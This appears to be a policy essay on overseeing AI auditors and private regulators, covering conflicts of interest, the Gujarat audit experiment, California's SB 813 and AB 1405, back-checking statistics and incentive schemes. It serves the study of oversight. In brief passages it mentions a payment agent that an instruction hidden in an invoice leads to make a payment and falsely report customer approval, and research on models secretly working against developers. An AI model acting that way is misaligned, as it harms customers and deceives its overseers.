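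The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report found that Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Its revenue from rating complex securities of this kind grew from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, when it made up 44 per cent of total revenue. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee, quotes a 2004 email at Standard & Poor's about changing rating criteria "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals".

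The agencies also had poor models and little data on nationwide falls in house prices, so these failures alone don't prove that payment distorted the ratings. Better evidence comes from corporate bonds, because Moody's started charging borrowers in 1970 and S&P only in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. Once S&P charged them too, the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose mainly for bonds that promised larger fees or were of lower quality.

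### Rules for a regulator that its clients pay

The mildest remedies leave the company free to choose and pay its regulator. Disclosure is the cheapest, but before 2008 investors could easily find out that borrowers paid for ratings, and most relied on the ratings anyway. Disclosure can even make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had advisers help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and paid some advisers more when the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when the people they advised knew about the payment, and those people did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

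Disclosure in AI also has to cover more than audit fees. AVERI, a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage that promotes audits of frontier AI, has named its funders. According to Fortune (2026), they include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, which publishes the AIUC-1 standard, and AVERI has also taken donations from current and former employees of frontier developers. Readers who know where the money comes from still can't tell whether it affects AVERI's advice.

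Limiting the share of fees that comes from any one client makes losing that client less damaging. European rules for financial auditors require extra safeguards when a major client provides more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees for three years running. A regulator with a $2 million client would need total fees of over $13 million to stay below that level. This is feasible in recruitment or banking, but a firm whose only clients are five frontier developers paying equal fees gets 20 per cent of its income from each. A limit also doesn't protect a firm from a reputation for strictness, which may drive away all its clients at once.

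A ban on payment tied to results stops a company from agreeing to pay the regulator only if the company passes. The ban should also cover bonuses for finding faults, which would encourage false alarms. But the company can still hire a different regulator next year, so the current one still risks losing the $10 million in the example.

Cooling-off periods address individual inspectors' conflicts of interest. An inspector who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it, and one who has just left the company may be examining a former colleague's work. Requiring a one-year gap between inspecting a company and working there, in either order, reduces both problems. It also shrinks an already small pool of experts and has little effect on someone willing to wait a year.

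Rotation limits how long a regulator can work for the same company. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years, while European rules generally require such companies to change audit firms after ten. Rotation works best when the company cannot end the contract early. If the regulator has a fixed five-year term and cannot renew it, leniency no longer earns the extra $10 million. But each new regulator has to learn the company's systems, and it may have won the contract because of its reputation for leniency.

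### California's independence terms

California's two 2026 laws use several of these mild remedies. The final text of SB 813, which the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces, lists what the Government Operations Agency must consider, at a minimum, when it writes the criteria for IVOs. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and Mondaq describe the terms for ordinary registered auditors.

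| Subject | SB 813, for IVOs | AB 1405, for registered auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The assessed company may pay "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results | No audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair independence or objectivity |
| Control | No operational or management dependence on the company or its affiliates, and freedom from its control in reaching conclusions | No evaluation of the auditor's own earlier work |
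| Staff | Conflict-of-interest policies, where appropriate | No seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the company during the audit; no one on the audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months |
| Disclosure | A yearly report on changes to governance policies or funding that affect independence | A signed statement that the audit followed the law |
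| Sanction | Suspension or loss of IVO status | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |

Earlier drafts of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final restriction applies only during the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating for a job soon after it ends. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from the law's independence rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

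SB 813 does not limit fees from one client or require rotation. An IVO could therefore depend on one developer for most of its income and still satisfy the ban on payment tied to results. The agency could address this in the criteria it must publish by May 2027, since the statute requires it to ensure that financial relationships do not affect an IVO's judgement.

### Assignment and pooled funding

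A third party can choose the auditor instead. In November 2026, the state's report recommended that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, rather than letting AI companies hire them as they do now, according to a CalMatters story republished by the Long Beach Post. It also recommended a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund a public computing service. The surcharge would add slightly more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a quick one, so a flat levy on developers would probably be better. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that by late November Newsom's administration had drafted legislation, which he wanted lawmakers to pass before he left office.

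Under pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund that pays the auditors, so no auditor is paid directly by the company it audits. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, has proposed that companies and governments both contribute, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic supports the idea. Pooling achieves little if each company still chooses its own auditor.

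The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) therefore combines the two remedies. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and fund the system from industry fees. Because the fees would be optional, a large developer that disliked its auditor could threaten to stop paying. The proposal is also based on the concern that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. That influence could also reach the officials who assign the auditors.

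Assignment also has practical problems. A randomly chosen auditor may know about cyberattacks when the job requires knowledge of biology. If only four firms are qualified, each will audit the same developer again before long. American lawmakers considered a similar system for credit ratings after 2008 and had the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) study it, but the SEC never adopted one.

### The Gujarat experiment

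The best evidence on assignment and central payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire a private auditor every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's air and water pollution and reported the results to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe their two-year experiment with this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

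They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 control plants kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator changed several things at once:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
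4. In the second year, they also paid auditors according to their accuracy, as measured by these back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but back-checks showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't.

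The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The heaviest polluters made most of the reductions. The fall in pollution is a rare and valuable result because it shows that better audits improved the outcome as well as the paperwork.

Because the researchers chose the groups at random, they can attribute these effects to the package as a whole. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the effects can't be explained simply by the new system attracting more honest people. But the researchers can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the fee and the back-checks. The accuracy payments began only in the second year, so comparing the years gives some evidence of their effect, but by then auditors had also had a year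 to get used to the system. A regulator that copied only the central pool therefore could not expect an 80 per cent improvement.

The package would probably work best for AI systems where a back-checker can repeat the auditor's measurement of a fault. A back-checker can repeat a test of planted payments much as Gujarat's staff repeated a smoke reading, and enough businesses use payment or recruitment software to make random assignment possible. The package would be much harder to apply to frontier models. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether a model is deceptive, so a back-checker cannot easily tell leniency from an honest mistake. Even the most limited frontier audit costs an estimated $300,000 or more, so repeating many audits would be expensive.

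Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could shut a plant down, whereas an auditor under AB 1405 gives its report to the company it audited. California's November recommendations would have verifiers give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Without a requirement like this, more truthful audits might change very little.

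### The dispute over competition

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, independent policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that competing auditors will do the minimum that the government's standard allows and otherwise compete on speed and cost. His main example is the rating agencies. He doubts that penalties will help, since they arrive late and are often small. The accountants of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a $745,000 fine, less than five months' fees from the client in the earlier example. He also doubts that customers will insist on strict audits. Someone buying a building wants the builder to follow the fire code, but someone buying an AI system may see light oversight as a sign that the developer concentrates on features.

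Evidence from credit ratings suggests that competition between agencies can make their ratings worse. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted default less accurately.

Hadfield and Clark would guard against leniency by requiring every licensed regulator to meet the same outcomes. The rating agencies never faced such a test. A 2006 American law barred the SEC from regulating the substance of their ratings or the methods behind them. The crisis therefore shows how competing private overseers behave when nobody checks their results, which Hadfield and Clark's model is supposed to do.

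The dispute depends on whether the licensing authority can measure the outcome in time. With the payment agent, stolen money shows up in bank statements within weeks, so a lenient regulator would soon have a bad record. Scholl's objection is very strong for a rare catastrophe, because the authority can't measure that outcome in time.

Fathom supports competition for much the same reasons as Hadfield and Clark. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a similar market, which companies would join voluntarily to gain trust and legal clarity, and argues that no company should assess itself. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* likewise stresses that assurance must be independent and "not the vendor checking its own work". But Scholl's complaint is about a company that hires its assessor, and an auditor chosen and paid by the vendor would pass that test.

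Scholl adds that Fathom's version gives the verifier fewer options than Hadfield and Clark's does. A private regulator that can impose fines can punish a client without losing its business, but a certifier whose only serious sanction is to refuse the certificate loses revenue whenever it does so.

Assigning auditors at random would remove their reason to please clients, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. This seems too pessimistic, because an authority could give more assignments to auditors that find more seeded faults, so that they compete on accuracy. Assigning whole regulators would be more disruptive, because a company would have to learn a new set of requirements whenever its regulator changed. The company could instead choose the regulator whose requirements it follows, while the authority chooses who inspects it.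 This would preserve competition in writing requirements, though not all of the savings that Hadfield and Clark expect from competition.

### Insurers as judges of risk

In AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the Institute for Law and AI supports private expertise but objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. It makes this objection to the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, and to a Connecticut pilot that may approve up to five IVOs. The institute would instead make liability insurance compulsory. An insurer that wrongly judged a developer to be safe would have to pay for the resulting harm, so it would have a financial reason to judge accurately.

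An insurer has an advantage over an auditor because it must pay claims when it misjudges a risk, while an auditor usually keeps its fee when it is wrong. But the developer would still choose its insurer, and insurers compete for business. An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy's limit. Suppose a disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year and would cost $20 billion, but the policy pays at most $1 billion. The insurer's expected loss is $1 million a year and society's is $20 million, so the insurer has much less reason than the public to pay for checks.

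Insurers can misjudge a risk even when their own money is at stake. Before 2008, AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage-related securities. When those securities fell in value, AIG could not meet its obligations, and the American government had to rescue it.

Insurers may also lack the information they need. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their customers use, how the customers govern those models, or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify what customers say about their safeguards. Compulsory insurance would therefore still need auditors. The insurer could hire them, so that whoever pays for the audit would at least lose money if it is wrong.

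### Pressure without payment

Evaluators can feel pressure even when they receive no fee. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR says it takes no funding from frontier laboratories. Yet a METR employee told California's Senate about "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, and METR used computing credits from OpenAI to investigate OpenAI. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand and does not identify any finding that an evaluator softened.

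Personal ties can also create doubt about impartiality. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR told Curi that he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR. The field is so small that a ban on all ties would exclude many of the people who understand the models. A regulator could more practically record ties before work begins and give the most sensitive judgements to someone without them.

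OpenAI's programme for outside assessors shows how much a company can control without tying payment to results. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four organisations will get some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

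Critics consider the access too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such programmes exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

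An assessor that depends on a company for access may avoid asking for too much. A private regulator should therefore have access that the company cannot withdraw for a fixed term, and full editorial control over its conclusions, which more than 200 researchers and evaluators also asked for in their September letter. It should also publish how many requests the company refused, for example nine out of 40 interviews.

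### Comparing payment arrangements

A licensing authority can measure whether payment affects findings by having two auditors examine the same system separately. The company chooses and pays one, and the authority chooses and pays the other. Suppose they examine 60 systems, each with a deliberately planted fault. Both find the fault in 38 systems and both miss it in 4. The authority's auditor alone finds it in 14, and the company's alone in 4. If auditors under the two arrangements were equally likely to find a fault, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

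This comparison would not show whether the problem was that companies chose their auditors or that they paid them. Companies may pick lenient firms, or ordinary firms may become lenient when a client pays them. To find out, the authority could assign the auditor in some cases but let the company pay, which would also answer a question that the Gujarat experiment left open. It should not simply compare pass rates of company-paid and centrally paid auditors across the market, because companies with something to hide may avoid the central scheme if they can.

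Back-checkers should not know who paid for the audits they review. The authority can remove the auditor's name, the fee and the verdict from each file, and mix company-paid audits with centrally paid ones before sending them to the back-checker. If the back-checker finds that auditors missed serious faults in 30 per cent of company-paid audits and 10 per cent of centrally paid ones, the payment arrangement is probably affecting the results. The authority would need about 60 audits in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

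Existing reports may contain warning signs. In Gujarat, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. If the payment standard allows up to five planted payments to succeed, and many reports give four or five while almost none give six or seven, the authority should repeat some of those tests. The clustering may be innocent, since a company can keep improving its controls until it just passes, but in that case a repeat test would give similar figures.

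The authority can also track which companies change regulators. If 30 per cent leave after a bad report and only 10 per cent leave after a good one, regulators have a financial reason to be lenient, whether or not they have acted on it. The authority should then look at where the departing companies go and back-check the regulators that gain the most of them.

Back-checkers can have conflicts of interest too. A rival regulator may win clients by discrediting the one it is checking, and a firm that hopes for future work from that regulator may be too lenient. The authority should pay back-checkers a fixed fee and include some sound audits in their workload, so that it can see whether they invent faults as well as whether they miss real ones.

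## Checking the private regulator itself

A private regulator can be free of conflicts of interest and still be bad at its job. The licensing authority can test applicants before licensing them, review their methods, re-examine some of their finished work, compare how their clients fare, and suspend or remove regulators that fail. California has written part of the legal framework for this, but no government has yet put a private AI regulator through the whole process.

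### The entry examination

Under SB 813, whose text GovBuddy reproduces, an applicant for IVO status must submit its qualifications and information addressing the state's designation criteria. It must also submit its proposed benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies, along with any documents the state needs to verify the rest of the application. All of this is paperwork, and an applicant could describe an excellent method that its staff carry out badly. The Government Operations Agency could fix this by adding a practical examination to its designation criteria.

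The examination would test whether applicants can find faults planted in AI systems. Suppose the authority gives each applicant 80 systems, 40 of them with a planted fault, and does not say how many have one. It fails any applicant that misses more than 7 of the 40 faults. An applicant that normally catches 90 per cent of such faults will pass about 96 per cent of the time, one that catches 80 per cent will pass about 44 per cent of the time, and one that catches 70 per cent will pass only about 6 per cent of the time. The authority should therefore decide beforehand whether catching 80 per cent is good enough. If it isn't, the examination needs more cases.

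The examination also needs a pass mark for the 40 sound systems, because an applicant could find every fault simply by flagging every system. The people who take the examination should be the ones who will carry out the audits, since a firm might otherwise send its two best engineers and later staff its audits with trainees.

### Reviewing the methods

The authority should ask which faults the applicant has tried each method on. A test can cover the right subject and still leave out the fault that matters, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

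The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets approved employees of the manufacturer do much of the certification work on its behalf. About 45 FAA officials oversaw roughly 1,500 such employees at Boeing. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a false sensor reading led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

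America's National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had used simulators to test how pilots would react if this software activated by mistake. But the simulations left out the sensor failure that would trigger it. On the real flights, the failed sensor also set off several other alarms, and the crews did not react as Boeing had assumed. A seeded fault should therefore reproduce the cause of a failure, including its other effects. In the payment agent's case, a tester could simply insert an unauthorised payment and see whether the controls stop it. But if an instruction hidden in an invoice caused the payment, the agent might also tell the second model that the customer had approved it, and the simpler test would miss this.

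SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups on standards and criteria, and the groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how these systems fail, but they would be helping to write the criteria for their own companies' assessors. Competitors may point out when a rival argues for criteria that favor itself, though they would all benefit from easy tests. The agency can ask the engineers which faults to look for without showing them the examination cases.

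### Back-checks

Suppose 10 per cent of the cases a private regulator clears should have failed. By the earlier sampling formula, re-examining 29 of the cleared cases at random gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. If the back-checker recognises only 80 per cent of the mistakes, it must re-examine 36 cases to have the same chance of finding one.

A sample of this size can reveal that a regulator makes mistakes, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often. If the back-checker finds 3 mistakes in 29 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 per cent. Measuring a rate near 10 per cent to within 5 points would take about 140 cases. When a regulator has few clients, the authority may have to repeat most of its audits to find a mistake. If the regulator has completed only 20 audits and 2 are wrong, the authority must repeat 16 for a 95 per cent chance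 of including at least one of the wrong ones.

The United States has checked financial auditors in this way for over 20 years. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its inspectors re-examine parts of selected audits and record a serious deficiency when the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB reports that they found at least one such deficiency in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent.

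These percentages do not measure the share of all American audits that are deficient, because the PCAOB selects most of the audits it inspects based on risk. A fall in the percentage may mean that auditors improved or that inspectors chose easier cases. A deficient audit can also reach the right conclusion by luck. An AI licensing authority should therefore draw a random sample to measure the error rate and a risk-based sample to catch the worst errors, and keep their results separate.

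Both samples have to stay secret. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and revised some of the files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

Inspections announced in advance can miss fraud, as a European breast implant scandal showed. European manufacturers of medical devices hire private certifiers, called notified bodies, which national authorities designate and supervise. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never had the implants tested. PIP hid the evidence before each visit. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women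 had received the implants.

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test product samples. National authorities must also review some of each body's assessments, and teams that include experts from other countries and the European Commission examine organizations that apply to become notified bodies. The PIP case is a good reason to test an inspection method on a company that is actively hiding something, and to apply the method to the product that customers receive. For the payment agent, this means unannounced tests of the live service rather than a demonstration copy.

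### Comparing outcomes

In Hadfield and Clark's model, government would judge private regulators mainly by whether they achieve the required outcomes. But the records of a regulator's clients can be a misleading measure of how well it regulates, because companies choose their regulators.

Suppose two regulators have 100 clients each. Every year, 2 per cent of careful companies and 10 per cent of careless ones have a serious incident. Careful companies tend to choose the stricter regulator, so it has 80 careful clients and 20 careless ones, while the lenient regulator has 20 careful clients and 80 careless ones. If neither regulator prevents any incidents, the strict one's clients will have 3.6 a year on average and the lenient one's 8.4. The strict regulator will seem to have cut incidents by more than half, although the difference comes entirely from which companies chose each regulator.

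Comparing total incidents can also make an effective regulator look worse than an ineffective one. Suppose insurers require careless companies to use the strict regulator, so it now has the 80 careless clients, and its work halves its clients' incidents. Its clients will have 4.2 incidents a year, compared with 3.6 for the clients of a lenient regulator that does nothing. An authority that looked only at the totals would remove the strict regulator, even though it is the one preventing incidents.

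The authority can compare companies that had similar records before they chose a regulator, but it can match them only on traits it has measured. It could also assign some companies to regulators at random. Giving every regulator the same cases with planted faults keeps differences between companies from affecting the comparison, but it tests only how well regulators find faults, not whether anyone fixes them.

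Any comparison needs data that SB 813 does not provide. An IVO's yearly report need not include audit results. The IVO may also redact the report for reasons that include protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it must keep the unredacted version for five years. UA.News reports that under California's November 2026 proposals, licensed IVOs would give the state their unredacted findings, turn the state's standards into test procedures, and assess models continuously.

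Even complete data would be of little use for comparing regulators of frontier developers. Suppose one regulator oversees three developers and another oversees two. In two years, the first group has six serious incidents and the second has one, so the first group's rate per developer is four times as high. If the true rates were equal, the first group would still have at least six of the seven incidents about 16 per cent of the time. This assumes that incidents are independent, but a single developer can dominate the count. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Any regulator with OpenAI as a client would probably have ranked last that year, even if it had done its job well.

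A market this small also weakens competition. If three regulators share five developers, each has one or two clients, and losing one could cost it half its income or more. The authority would hesitate to remove any of the three, because the other two would have to take on developers whose systems they did not know. For frontier AI, the authority would do better to judge regulators by seeded cases and repeated audits than to rely on competition between them.

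### Suspension and removal

SB 813 requires the agency's procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation to address six matters. It does not specify how to detect them, but the agency could collect evidence on each.

| Ground in SB 813 | Evidence the agency could use |
|---|---|
| Failure to follow appropriate standards | Back-checks of completed audits |
| Material misrepresentation in the application, audit reports or disclosures | Comparison of the promised methods with the working papers |
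| Conflicts of interest that impair independence | Funding records, and duplicate audits that the state pays for |
| Inadequate documentation | Attempts by a second auditor to repeat the work from the file |
| Conduct that casts doubt on integrity, objectivity or competence | Missed seeded faults, and reports from staff or clients |
| Lapses in cybersecurity | An authorised attack on the IVO's own systems |

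Missing dangerous faults is not a separate ground for suspension, although the agency could treat it as evidence of incompetence. "Appropriate standards" is also vague. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards and more demanding ones, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The signed law instead has the agency draw on existing standards, so an IVO facing suspension could dispute which ones applied. Under the November proposals, the state would set the standards and could revoke the licence of an auditor without sufficient independence or technical expertise, CalMatters reports.

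The authority needs milder sanctions as well, or it will put off acting until the case is extreme. It could first double the number of back-checks, then bar the regulator from taking new clients, then suspend it. If the regulator's errors are putting people in danger, suspension should take effect at once, and the regulator could appeal afterwards. Under California's proposals, emergency shutdown orders would likewise stay in force while a court reviews them.

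Removing a regulator leaves the systems it approved in use. The authority should have other regulators re-examine those systems, starting with the ones that could do the most harm, and give the removed regulator's clients a fixed period to find another regulator. It should also keep old complaints about regulators, because a pattern may take years to appear. Under an early draft of California's AB 1405, the state would have kept reports about an auditor while the auditor was enrolled and for ten years afterward, according to a State Senate analysis.

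### Paying regulators to stay vigilant

Removal is a threat for extreme cases. A licensing authority can also use money to encourage good work, but the obvious payment scheme may backfire. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to compare two ways for a government to pay private regulators.

In the model, AI companies race to bring a new capability to market. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster. Each regulator first chooses to be either thorough, which costs more, or lax. Companies see this choice before deciding how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only when their regulator is thorough. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it down. In the main example, unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast and run a 60 per cent risk of disaster, a thorough regulator catches 60 per cent of them,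 and a lax one catches none.

A "bounty incentive" pays a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant incentive" pays the regulator for every company it oversees, but the government takes the money back if it finds that the regulator missed an unsafe one. Suppose being thorough costs the regulator 1 unit per company, the payment is 1.2 units, and companies behave safely only when their regulator is thorough.

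| | Profit of a thorough regulator | Profit of a lax regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty incentive | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a thorough regulator deters companies from unsafe behavior, so it catches nobody and earns nothing to cover its costs. Regulators therefore learn to be lax, and companies become unsafe again. Under the vigilant incentive, a thorough regulator keeps its payment because its clients are safe, while a lax one has to return the money.

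Bova and colleagues then simulate 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. With bounties, almost nothing improves. With vigilant incentives, many regulators become thorough in cases where society would want companies to be safer than they choose to be. Some become lax again once all the companies behave well, because for a while no company exploits the laxness. A larger payment would keep more regulators thorough, but they would also slow companies down where the risk is too small to justify it.

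In the model, private regulators do better than direct government regulation because they stop investing where oversight does little good. A government regulator prevents more unsafe behaviour but also slows down many more harmless projects. This comparison is less convincing than the one between the two payments, because it rests on the assumption that a government regulator always works at full strength, whatever the level of risk.

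Companies in the model are also matched with a regulator, so they cannot shop for a lenient one, and the model leaves out collusion. The assumption that matters most is that the government always discovers when a regulator has missed an unsafe company. If it discovers only a share q of these failures, a lax regulator keeps its money the rest of the time. Assuming that lax regulators catch nobody, thoroughness then pays only if:

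**payment > extra cost of thorough work ÷ q**

If thorough work costs an extra $500,000 per client and the government discovers a quarter of the failures, the payment has to exceed $2 million. With the payment of 1.2 units in the example, the government would have to discover more than 83 per cent of failures. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government able to monitor AI companies itself.

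An authority can also create a bounty by accident if it publicly ranks regulators by the number of faults they find. A regulator whose clients have become safer will then fall down the list. Ranking regulators by the share of seeded faults they find would avoid this. The authority could also create something close to a vigilant incentive without public money by having each regulator deposit a bond, which the regulator forfeits if a back-check finds a serious fault it should have caught.

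### Who could do the work

The few organisations that can test frontier models are small. One of them, METR, announced in October 2024 that it would receive $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme. If a moderate-assurance audit costs at least $1 million, as Brundage and colleagues estimate, the grant would pay for at most 17 audits. METR had a few dozen staff in 2025, while OpenAI had several thousand.

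The agreements OpenAI announced in November show how much work falls to these few organisations. METR will carry out two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. If four other developers wanted the same, they would mostly have to ask the same organisations. An authority that wanted someone to back-check METR might find that the best-qualified candidate was also assessing OpenAI.

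Back-checks for frontier models would need far more people and money than this. Repeating 29 audits at the lowest assurance level would cost $8.7 million to $17.4 million, if there were that many to repeat. Back-checks are much more manageable for simpler products. If five private regulators oversee payment software, and each back-check takes two examiners two weeks, 29 back-checks per regulator would keep about 13 people busy all year.

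Raising standards too quickly can also cause a shortage of regulators. After the EU tightened its rules for notified bodies, too few were available to recertify existing medical devices in time, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to as late as 2028. An AI authority could avoid some of this by licensing regulators for one kind of product at a time.

The authority cannot contract out all of its expertise, because it would have no way to judge the contractors. It needs staff who can plant a convincing fault, repeat a test and spot a weak statistical argument. SB 813 provides no money for these staff. According to the Governor of California, the Government Operations Agency relied on the state's emergency office and four outside advisers for the November report. That is enough to write recommendations, but supervising licensees is permanent work, and the state would have to compete with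 AI companies for people who can do it.

Those experts also need protection from politicians. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A governor who wanted to help or punish an AI company could put similar pressure on a state authority. Fixed terms for senior examiners would help, as would requiring them to publish the results of every examination and back-check on a set date, without anyone's approval.
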